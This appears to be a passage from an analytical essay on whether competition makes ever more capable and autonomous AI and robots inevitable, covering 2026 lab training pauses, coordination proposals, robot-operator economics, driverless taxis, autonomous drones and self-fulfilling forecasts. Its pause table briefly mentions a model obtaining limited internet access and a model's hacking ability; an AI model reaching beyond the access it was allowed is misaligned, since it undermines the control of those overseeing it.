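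The largest training runs have recently grown fivefold a year, or about 20 per cent every six weeks, so a six-week delay would set a company back but not stop it from competing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up part of the lost time. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capability to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay there, the company could be slowed for longer than the delay lasts.

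| Limit | What prompted it | How long it held | What rivals did meanwhile | Reason given for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons | Employees' protests in 2018 | Six years and eight months | Sought military contracts; OpenAI dropped a similar ban | International competition for leadership in AI |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Concern in 2023 about future models | 29 months | Adopted broadly similar policies | A lone pause might let the least careful set the pace |
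| OpenAI: training for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Continued to release models | Better monitoring and more secure research environments |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model's limited access to the internet | 11 days | Anthropic and Google announced new models | Tests and repairs complete |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A decision to require higher standards | At least six weeks, from November | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence | Not yet over |

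### Attempts to slow down together

Some people inside the companies wanted a common pace instead of separate pauses. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Of these, Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too, while Musk posted "Dario is right".

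So the companies pledged the part that each could do alone. Evaluators could provide the verification that an agreement to slow down would need, though they do not slow a company down by themselves. METR and Redwood's review shows that outsiders with access can find weaknesses a company has missed, but it took place before the September pledges and so does not show whether anyone has kept them.

The American government could bind every company in the country, but it declined to slow them. President Trump had already said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he repeated his refusal on 29 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). That day he and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor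 and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A company could meet all these terms while developing AI as fast as it liked, so even perfect compliance would be little evidence about step 3.

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. UA.News quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". His proposals include risk assessments before each new training run and before release, mandatory testing, and a regulator with the power to ban the release of models that are too dangerous. Within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Self-imposed limits on capability itself are rare in the record so far, but this one would apply at a level that no company has publicly claimed to have reached, which makes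 it much easier to offer than a limit at the next level.

Laws might also suit companies that can already afford to comply. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's essay appeared. That does not make his argument wrong. If a company that holds back alone loses out to competitors, a sincere company and a self-interested one would both want a law that covers their rivals.

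### Would the claim have predicted these pauses?

A company that thinks only of profit would also pause after a serious incident. Suppose two more weeks of training are worth 10 to it, and another breach would cost it 200 in lawsuits, lost customers and official inquiries. If the chance of a breach in those two weeks is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 20, so the company should stop. Once its engineers have cut the chance to 2 per cent, the expected loss is 4, and it should start again. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI twice followed this pattern of stopping after an incident, making repairs and restarting.

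A company that cared about the people its models might harm would also restart once it believed the danger had passed, though it might wait longer. We therefore cannot infer the company's motive from its pauses after incidents. The pauses are evidence against an extreme form of the claim, in which a leading company can never risk stopping at all. But step 3 is about whether limits last, and OpenAI never meant these pauses to last, just as the biologists who met at Asilomar never meant theirs to.

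A broader study of abandoned AI projects suggests that visible harm changes what organisations do. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of them, most often over discrimination or over privacy and security. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI and collected 12 cases of abandoned projects, but ethical concerns contributed to only three of those. Technical problems such as poor data or weak performance contributed to 11, and shortages of money, computing power or expertise to six.

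The two sets of cases differ partly because the database exists to record harm. About 85 per cent of its abandoned systems were already in use when their owners gave them up, often partly because of public criticism or the law. In the survey, most projects ended before anyone outside could object. One organisation tried to build its own large language model to compete with industry, but gave up because of technical problems, limited resources and its internal priorities. The claim allows for limits of cost like this one. In five further cases, people told the researchers that their organisation should have stopped but went ahead, and none of them gave an ethical concern as the reason to stop.

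Twelve projects are too few for precise conclusions, and none of this evidence comes from the pauses at the leading laboratories. Still, the 2026 record is consistent with organisations stopping mainly for practical reasons until harm becomes public, and for ethical or legal reasons afterwards. Chappidi and Singh also found that abandoned systems often come back. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh. Many of the people surveyed expected their organisations to return to dropped projects, for instance when they had more time or staff.

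Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the claim. The company gave up six weeks of pretraining even though no incident had forced it to and no rival had promised to do the same. But self-interest could explain some of this too, because Anthropic would lose its lead if someone stole its model weights, and business customers may pay more for a model they trust. The delay is also shorter than the few months that Amodei says usually separate the leading American companies, so Anthropic may have judged that it could wait without falling behind.

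Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. If a rival had released a clearly better model by then, another extension would hurt the company much more than the first six weeks did. It would also be much better evidence that a company can keep to its own limit under pressure.

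## Does the same pressure push robots towards autonomy?

Step 4 of the argument is that machines become more autonomous as well as more capable. This follows only if somebody gains by taking people out of the work. In robotics that gain is easy to calculate, because a robot's owner has to pay whoever watches it.

Suppose an operator costs $30 an hour. The table shows what this adds to the cost of running each robot. It also shows how much help a robot can get in an hour if its operator is always busy and no two robots need help at once.

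| Robots per operator | Operator cost per robot-hour | Saving from this step | Help available per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | | 60 minutes |
| 10 | $3.00 | $27.00 | 6 minutes |
| 100 | $0.30 | $2.70 | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 | $0.03 | $0.27 | 3.6 seconds |

The second step saves a tenth as much as the first, although it is probably harder. A robot that gets six minutes of help an hour can leave anything unusual to its operator. With 36 seconds, it has to handle most unusual situations itself, and because each is rare, engineers have few examples to work from. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the problem around 2008 in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*. Engineers would fix a robot's most frequent failure, then find a rarer one and fix that. Buyers rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then rolled over somebody's feet,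 but they would forgive a fault that came after six months.

So autonomy might level off once each operator could look after ten or twenty robots, unless there are a great many robots. A developer pays for an improvement once but saves money on every robot. A saving of $2.70 an hour on a million robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, comes to $5.4 billion a year, which would pay for a great deal of engineering. On a thousand robots it comes to only $5.4 million. The pressure to remove the last operators is therefore strong for robots that already exist in large numbers, but a robot that needs constant help is unlikely to become that common.

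The first saving can also be slow to arrive. In October 1995 an experimental Carnegie Mellon vehicle crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the time. Somebody still had to sit in it, so a haulage company using such a vehicle would have saved no wages.

Owners can also cut costs without making their robots more autonomous. One way is to hire remote operators in a poorer country. If an operator there costs $5 an hour, moving from one robot per operator to ten saves $4.50 per robot per hour instead of $27. Another way is to make the workplace more predictable. Many factory vehicles follow wires under the floor, a technique from the 1960s. According to Moravec, the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install. They also fix the routes, so they make sense only in a large factory that seldom changes.

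### Moravec's forecasts

Moravec expected robots to improve as computers did. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) forecast four generations of general-purpose robot, each with a date and a computing speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). In the later article he raised the speeds but largely kept the timetable.

| Ability | Date forecast in 1993 | Speed needed, 1993 estimate | Speed needed, 2008 estimate |
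|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | 20,000 MIPS |
| Small mammal | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS | 5 million MIPS |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 3 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS |

He estimated the last figure from the retina, which detects about 10 million edges and movements a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to detect each one, or 1,000 MIPS in total. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he multiplied and rounded up to 100 million MIPS. This assumes that a gram of tissue does about as much computing in the rest of the brain as in the retina.

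Computing power has advanced faster than Moravec predicted, but household robots are behind his forecast. By 2022 a single H100 chip could do ten times as many operations a second as he thought a human brain's work would take, although his instructions and the chip's operations are not quite the same thing. He also expected that by 2010 robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Households bought small robots that clean floors instead. Rodney Brooks, who cofounded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, puts the company's total at 55 million. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and other posts on his website, he judged in mid-2026 that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home.

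Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain, because brains must then have an ability that computers lack. It is too early to say that this has happened. A 700-watt chip would soon drain a mobile robot's battery, and researchers have had such chips for only a few years. Researchers may also lack data rather than some undiscovered principle.

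Moravec's observation about which skills are hard has held up better than his predicted dates. In the early 1970s, programs could solve calculus problems about as well as a first-year student, while robots with cameras and arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1993 Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the only machine roboticists could build to move the pieces was complex and unreliable. Moravec concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting. He argued that animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made large parts of the brain very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and machines can overtake them more easily.

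Evolution may not be the whole explanation. Developers could also train language models on trillions of tokens of written human reasoning. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out that robots need data on touch, motion and physical contact, of which there is far less, and that simulations lack the complexity of the real world. If a shortage of data is the main obstacle, companies can reduce it by paying people to produce more.

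### Will humanoids learn to use their hands?

Moravec thought mechanical arms were already good enough for manual work and only the robot's brain was missing. Brooks thinks hands are a large part of the problem. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robot hands still have two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, or use suction cups.

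His main argument concerns how developers train humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but in each case engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. For speech, they used methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep what a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch. Yet in 2025 Tesla and Figure said they would train their humanoids on videos of people at work.

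Brooks thinks such videos leave out too much. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one Swedish demonstration, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped matches and took four times as long. He also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. They usually train a robot to choose its next action from what its sensors register at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

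One reader replied in the comments that sceptics once said a machine could not master words without experience of the things they refer to, and that language models then did remarkably well on text alone. Brooks himself writes that their success made his head spin. This is a good objection to any claim that robots must sense what people sense. The match test does not refute it, because the test shows how someone who learned with touch copes without it, and a robot might learn another method from the start. But language models were trained on text from the internet, and nobody has a comparable record of hands at work.

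Figure answers that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so it can learn directly from everyday video. Its chief executive also argues that without one humanoid that can do millions of tasks, we would need millions of kinds of robot. If such a machine worked, it would help with the problem of numbers, because a general-purpose design could reach a million units much sooner than a specialised one. Other developers are closer to Brooks's view. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which the founder of Weave Robotics said that today's humanoids, like Apple's failed 1990s handheld computer, the Newton, are the right idea before the technology is ready.

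Brooks has an interest in the dispute because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why anyone would build those when humanoids are about to take over. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" in the same week that it reported iRobot's bankruptcy. The bankruptcy is poor evidence about either side's forecasts, since a company can fail while people keep buying similar products from others.

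### Batteries, motors and falling over

A humanoid's body has limits that better software cannot remove. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoids' batteries lasted minutes rather than hours and that the robots could not recharge themselves. Their motors are also unlikely to become cheaper as fast as chips did, because engineers could keep shrinking the parts of a chip, but a motor has to be large enough to lift its load. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of what it is now. At recent rates, the price of a given level of chip performance falls that much in about four years. Brooks may be too pessimistic about price, because mass production has made batteries and solar panels far cheaper without shrinking them much.

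Robots become harder to make safe as they get bigger. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that its motors then need at least eight times the energy to keep it balanced. If it topples, the fall alone releases 16 times as much energy, because the robot is eight times as heavy and falls from twice the height. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it is walking. An ordinary factory robot has a red emergency button that cuts power to its motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button.

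The best reply from developers is a comment under Brooks's essay, apparently from the company that makes the humanoid Digit. The commenter argues that motors can now imitate the springiness of human legs, and notes that factories already keep many robots apart from people. A humanoid can therefore work behind a barrier while engineers develop a safer one, which the company expected to take 24 months. This answers the objection for factories, but is much less useful for elderly care, where a robot would have to help people out of bed. Makers have begun to offer lighter humanoids, which are safer, but Brooks points out that a light robot cannot support a person's weight.

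### What factories are buying

Buyers of industrial robots have mostly chosen machines that look nothing like people. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed about 603,000 new ones, a rise of 11 per cent. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with a world average of 152 (IFR, 2026). If other countries have similar uses for robots, most have far fewer than they could use.

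Growth has been less steady than these totals suggest. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, 2 per cent below the peak two years before, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). In 2025 China accounted for 59 per cent of the world's installations, while installations in the European Union fell 11 per cent, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). China installed 354,000 robots that year, almost 60,000 more than in 2024, according to the Romanian site CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*. The rest of the world therefore installed about 249,000, up from about 247,000 in 2024, so China accounted for nearly all the growth.

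Chinese competition has not yet pushed European factories to buy more robots, contrary to what step 2 of the argument might suggest. Germany's installations fell partly because its car industry was struggling, and a firm that is losing sales may be unable to afford the machines that would help it compete. Government policy also matters. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that puts robotics at the centre of Chinese industry. The federation sees no sign that long-term growth is ending and forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, though it represents companies that sell robots.

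These machine counts also do not measure autonomy, since a welding arm that repeats one movement behind a fence counts as much as a robot that finds its own way around. Sales of transport robots are somewhat better evidence. Moravec wrote around 2008 that only 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work worldwide. According to IFR, companies sold 117,000 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, nearly half of all professional service robots sold. The two categories may not match exactly, but the difference is large.

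Humanoids are still rare. A separate IFR report counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, or roughly one for every 86 industrial robots installed, according to the Bulgarian site Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. Buyers used some of them to gather training data rather than to do a job, which suggests that developers also think they lack data. Carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten. Bank of America forecast shipments of about 90,000 in 2026, roughly thirteen times the 2025 sales count, and 1.2 million by 2030.

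Many demonstrations exaggerate what humanoids can do alone. Brooks wrote in January that a person was remotely controlling the humanoids whenever companies showed them handling objects in front of an audience, and that plans for robots in customers' homes also relied on remote operators. With one operator per robot, the owner saves money only if the operator costs less than the worker the robot replaces. According to IFR, as reported by The Robot Report, humanoids meant to fill labour shortages need human-level dexterity and productivity.

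### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars are Brooks's main example of how long deployment takes. He heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. By mid-2026 it had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks had predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not serve 50 large American cities before 2028, and he now considers that forecast safe. He was right when many companies were wrong, though any delay counts in favour of a forecaster who predicts only that something won't happen before a given date.

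Several competitors have left. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to offer a regular service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service late that year and shut it down in December 2024. Brooks says Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems. Uber later began offering Waymo's cars through its own app, so a company that stops developing a technology can still benefit from it.

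Waymo's cars have no driver, but the company still employs many people. Some answer calls from passengers, and others look at images from a car's cameras and tell it what to do. Gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks thinks that whether such services make a profit, and therefore survive, will depend on how often people have to intervene.

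A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the weakness of this arrangement. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived together that the staff could not keep up and stationary cars blocked junctions. The calculation at $30 an hour holds only if robots need help at different times, but a power cut or an earthquake makes them all need it at once. A company that wants to be ready for such a day has to pay for extra operators who are idle most of the time.

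Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. A shortage of human help thus led the company to make the cars more autonomous, much as the claim predicts. But in May 2026, according to Brooks, Waymo moved the other way and stopped using freeways after several safety incidents. On 4 July its cars were again part of an hours-long traffic jam. Among its competitors, Amazon's Zoox covered a smaller area, and Tesla still put a person in its taxis or in a car behind.

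### Robots that people stopped making

Companion robots have a much poorer record. Mafalda Gamboa, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, made a poem from opening sentences in robotics papers that describe robots as increasingly present in daily life (*Robots are Increasingly*, 2025). Gamboa objects that most sociable robots rarely leave the laboratory. Jibo, a talking robot for the home, went on sale in 2017, but its maker ran out of money and shut down the servers the robot depended on. Moxie, an $800 robot meant to help children develop social skills, was discontinued abruptly and without refunds. SoftBank stopped making the humanoid Pepper in 2020, reportedly after losing money on it from the start.

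NAO, another popular humanoid, is now used mainly in research, where a hidden person often controls it. Gamboa quotes a study that cites the growing number of papers about social robots as evidence of their spread, although the increase shows only that more researchers are writing about them. She admits that she once made a similar claim about drones.

She picked her examples to make a point, and she acknowledges that vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and factory arms have done well, so the examples do not show that robots in general are in decline. They are still a useful check on the claim. These companies never found enough customers to pay for the next improvement, so competition had little chance to drive one. Christensen's disk makers, by contrast, improved their products past what customers wanted.

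### Weapons that lose contact with their operators

Gamboa agrees that one kind of robot, the drone, is spreading, and it worries her more than the others. Armies want autonomous drones for a reason that has little to do with wages. A person usually controls a small military drone by radio, and an enemy can jam the link. Even if pilots worked for nothing, an army would want a drone that could carry on after losing contact. This pressure does not shrink as operators become a smaller part of the cost, and it grows as jamming improves.

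The Stanford review lists jamming among the obstacles to wider use of military robots, along with cybersecurity and ethical concerns about machines that kill. It also says cheap, autonomous robots that can cope with lost communications are transforming important parts of warfare. The Pentagon is investing in them partly to reduce the danger to soldiers and partly because crewed vehicles and aircraft cost much more.

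Armies can get around jamming without making drones fully autonomous. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones that a person controls through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. A drone can also steer itself without choosing what to attack. But nobody can approve a target over a broken link, so an army that often loses contact with its drones will be tempted to let them choose their own targets.

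Manufacturers have little control over this. The Chinese company DJI says it opposes the use of its drones in combat but cannot control what buyers do with them. Gamboa thinks DJI could do more, for example by programming drones not to fly in war zones, though she expects that people would soon get round this.

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general asked for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three. Governments had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025. Many proposals would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control and regulate the rest.

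Verification would be harder than for giant data centres, which satellites can see. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that does not may differ only in their software, which the owner could change after the inspectors had left.

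## Does believing the claim help to make it true?

A government that cannot inspect its rival's drones has to act on what it believes about them. If it expects the rival to let drones choose their own targets, it may let its own drones do so, and the rival may then follow. In 1948 Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. A sound bank, for example, can fail because its customers hear that it is failing and all withdraw their money. Forecasts about machines can work similarly, although they need not start out false.

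### How Moore's forecast became a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, published a forecast about the cheapest way to make computer chips. Putting more components on a chip lowered the cost of each component, but it also raised the chance of a flaw that ruined the chip. The cost per component was therefore lowest at a certain number of components, and that number had doubled every year as factories improved. From a graph with five points, Moore forecast that the number would reach 65,000 by 1975.

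In 1975 Moore changed his forecast to a doubling about every two years. He later told Ethan Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around it then. By the mid-1980s, according to Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006), the industry identified its own pace with Moore's law. Mollick gives much of the credit for this change to competition from Japan. In the late 1970s most American firms were late with a new memory chip because they were trying out methods meant for the generation after it. Earlier, so few firms could make such chips that a delay would have held up the whole generation. This time Japanese firms improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years before the American firms, and had three quarters of it by 1983.

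A chipmaker's costs fell quickly as it made more chips, so latecomers had high costs just as prices were falling. This hurt firms that were too slow, as well as firms that tried to jump ahead and were late as a result. Competition therefore pushed chipmakers towards a common pace.

Chipmakers also depended on their suppliers. A new generation of chips needs finer printing equipment, purer materials and better testing machines, all at about the same time and mostly from different companies. A supplier loses the order if it is late, but has no buyers if it is three years early. To coordinate the timing, the American industry's trade association organised a roadmap from 1992. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked out what the industry would need over the next 15 years, according to the National Research Council's *International Technology Roadmaps*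 (2004). Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the roadmap continued until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

Each supplier could now see what the others were aiming for and by when, and could invest on the assumption that they would manage it. If they had all expected a new generation every four years, it would have made sense for each of them to work to that schedule instead. But the shared timetable did not hold anyone back, since a firm that knew when its rivals planned to release a product also knew which date it had to beat. The National Research Council's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) describes faster progress in chips in the late 1990s, especially in memory and microprocessors.

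The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), argues that steady trends in technology last partly because engineers and others believe they will. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie he had decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert expected better chips to make it about four times as fast, so the designer used enough processors in parallel to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. According to MacKenzie, designers at the time broadly agreed on how fast supercomputers would improve, and used this expected rate to judge what their competitors would build.

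The same expectation also limited their ambition. A much faster machine would have been more likely to fail and would have cost more, and few supercomputers sold for over $20 million. So designers aimed for the speed they thought they needed instead of the highest speed they could reach.

### What belief could not do

MacKenzie does not think that believing in a trend is enough to keep it going, and the history of chips supports him. When Moore revised his forecast in 1975, he and others in the industry expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to be on sale within a few years. It failed because natural background radiation disturbed the stored data. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. It had the money, the engineers and a strong commercial reason to get there, but the chips became too hot, and ordinary processors stayed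 below about 4 gigahertz for years. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead.

A smooth curve is also weak evidence that belief caused it. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20 and the total doubles every year, costs fall by 20 per cent a year, whether or not anyone has made a forecast. Van Gerven reports in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Moore said his law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry", but Moore was not a neutral judge of its importance.

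The curve was also less smooth than people thought. Moore's 1975 graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because none on sale was close to the limit of what factories could make. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without making this clear. Mollick thinks these articles helped persuade the public that Moore's law had always held.

The roadmaps and the ETA10 designer's account are better evidence than the curve, because they show people using a forecast to decide what to build. I think shared expectations probably made progress in chips faster and more regular. But each step still had to be physically possible, and nobody knows how much slower progress would have been without Moore's law.

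### Promises that turn into obligations

Chipmakers had decades of success to justify their expectations. In a newer field, people may have to invest before anyone has shown that the technology is useful. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises about the future matter most at this stage.

Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises become requirements. He and Arie Rip later developed this idea together. Suppose some researchers announce that a new material could make batteries twice as good. If a government believes them, it may set up a programme to develop the material. Companies then worry about being left out, and the researchers have to deliver what they had only said was possible. By then, a company that ignores the material has to explain itself to its shareholders, although nobody has yet made a better battery.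 *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of research on such effects.

One of Van Lente's cases, the race for high-definition television, also shows the limits of the process. Japan took the lead, and in the 1980s European governments and manufacturers paid for a rival system because they feared losing their industry. Both systems were largely analogue. In 1990 an American company proposed a fully digital one, and Europe gave up its own system a few years later. High-definition television did arrive, as promised, but Europe had spent a great deal on a design that hardly anyone used.

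### Who gains from saying that AI is inevitable?

Promising certain success can help people raise money. The technology researcher danah boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, writes that venture capitalists want to hear such certainty in a sales pitch, and that the National Science Foundation does too. She adds that critics of technology have a similar incentive, because predictions of disaster appeal to their funders and make for good opinion pieces. She doesn't think such certainty is always bad. Scientists planning space missions talk as if those missions were settled, which helps large teams work together for years, but tight budgets and politics keep the scientists in check. She sees fewer such checks on AI companies.

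The Mechanize essay argues that the full automation of work is inevitable, and ends with the question "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" and a notice that the company is hiring software engineers. Drago regards this recruitment as the purpose of the argument. He compares Mechanize to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. He says that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything.

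That objection is too strong. Someone can believe an outcome is certain and still want it sooner, or want to be the one who profits from it. Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, so they have a reason to recruit. Their self-interest doesn't make their argument false, either, and the argument should be judged on the evidence. The same applies to Drago, whose company, Workshop Labs, would benefit if people believed AI could develop in another direction. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, especially when the evidence comes only from the people making it.

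Talk of inevitability also affects arguments about regulation. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that such talk makes AI's present course seem essential to America's prosperity and global dominance, which makes that course harder to contest. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), finds it suspicious that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He warns that once we accept that superintelligence is coming, we stop asking whether anyone should build it.

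Companies often combine the claim that AI progress is inevitable with a warning about a rival. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the American government for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material, arguing that China might otherwise win. This argument implies that the future is still open, because laws could threaten the American lead only if they made a difference. The argument does not always succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although in December President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

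The belief that AI will soon be very powerful can also lead people to restrain it. Many who signed letters asking for a pause did so because they expected rapid progress. The belief that limits are futile does more to weaken restraint. MacKenzie gives an example from the Cold War. Some people disliked the growing accuracy of nuclear missiles because it might tempt a country to strike first at its opponent's forces. They often felt unable to oppose it because they assumed that no arms control agreement could stop it, and their failure to oppose it helped make it possible.

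### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States reacted to a Soviet missile build-up that had hardly begun. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence warned that the Soviets might have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a promise to close the "missile gap".

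By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the American estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower. The missile gap was in America's favour. Kennedy had already expanded the missile programme that spring, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then Johnson, admitted that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

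The Soviet Union then had a real gap to close. This was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, and by about 1970 his successors had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans. The assurance game would predict this. A state that wrongly expects its rival to race will race itself, which gives the rival a good reason to race.

But the build-up also had other causes. Work on Minuteman began before Kennedy's campaign, some air force commanders wanted thousands of missiles, and the build-up continued after the satellites had shown that the gap did not exist. Accurate information about a rival may come too late to stop a race, because by then people have placed orders and built careers on the race.

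It is harder to say whether Americans are making a similar mistake about AI. Chinese policy has emphasized spreading AI through ordinary industries, which is not the same as racing to superintelligence. But DeepSeek has said its goal is AGI, and a government can change its priorities faster than it can build missiles.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer who accepts that the outcome is inevitable may conclude there is nothing wrong with helping to bring it about. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) and took it more seriously than most of its critics do. If we judge acts by their consequences, we have to compare what happens if a scientist takes a job developing weapons with what happens if somebody else takes it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, it is hard to say what good refusing the job would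 do.

Glover separated this from the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. He imagined 100 hungry villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans, and 100 bandits who each steal one bowl. The bandits feel guilty, so next time each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm. So a thousand engineers who each improve a dangerous machine imperceptibly could not all claim to have done nothing.

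But this does not answer an engineer who says that somebody else would have done the same work. That excuse is strongest if the replacement is just as good, can start at once and would be no more careless, and if refusing the job would influence nobody. An accountant at an AI company may come close to meeting these conditions. If the replacement would be more careless, the argument can be a reason to take the job.

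Researchers are often harder to replace. If a company fills a vacancy by hiring from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, and so on until someone joins from another field or a job stays empty. One person's refusal can matter a good deal even when it can't change the final outcome. Suppose 100 equally productive people would finish a project in five years, but one refuses to work on it and isn't replaced. If the work divides evenly, the other 99 need about 18 more days. That delay would prevent about 50 deaths if the finished machine would cause 1,000 a year, or result in about 50 more deaths if the machine would save 1,000 lives a year.

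Glover also thought we should count the less obvious effects of an act, including its influence on other people. If ten engineers could do a job and each would accept it because the other nine would, each is right that they are replaceable. But this is true only because the others reason the same way. A public refusal might change what some of them expect, and an acceptance makes the work seem more normal.

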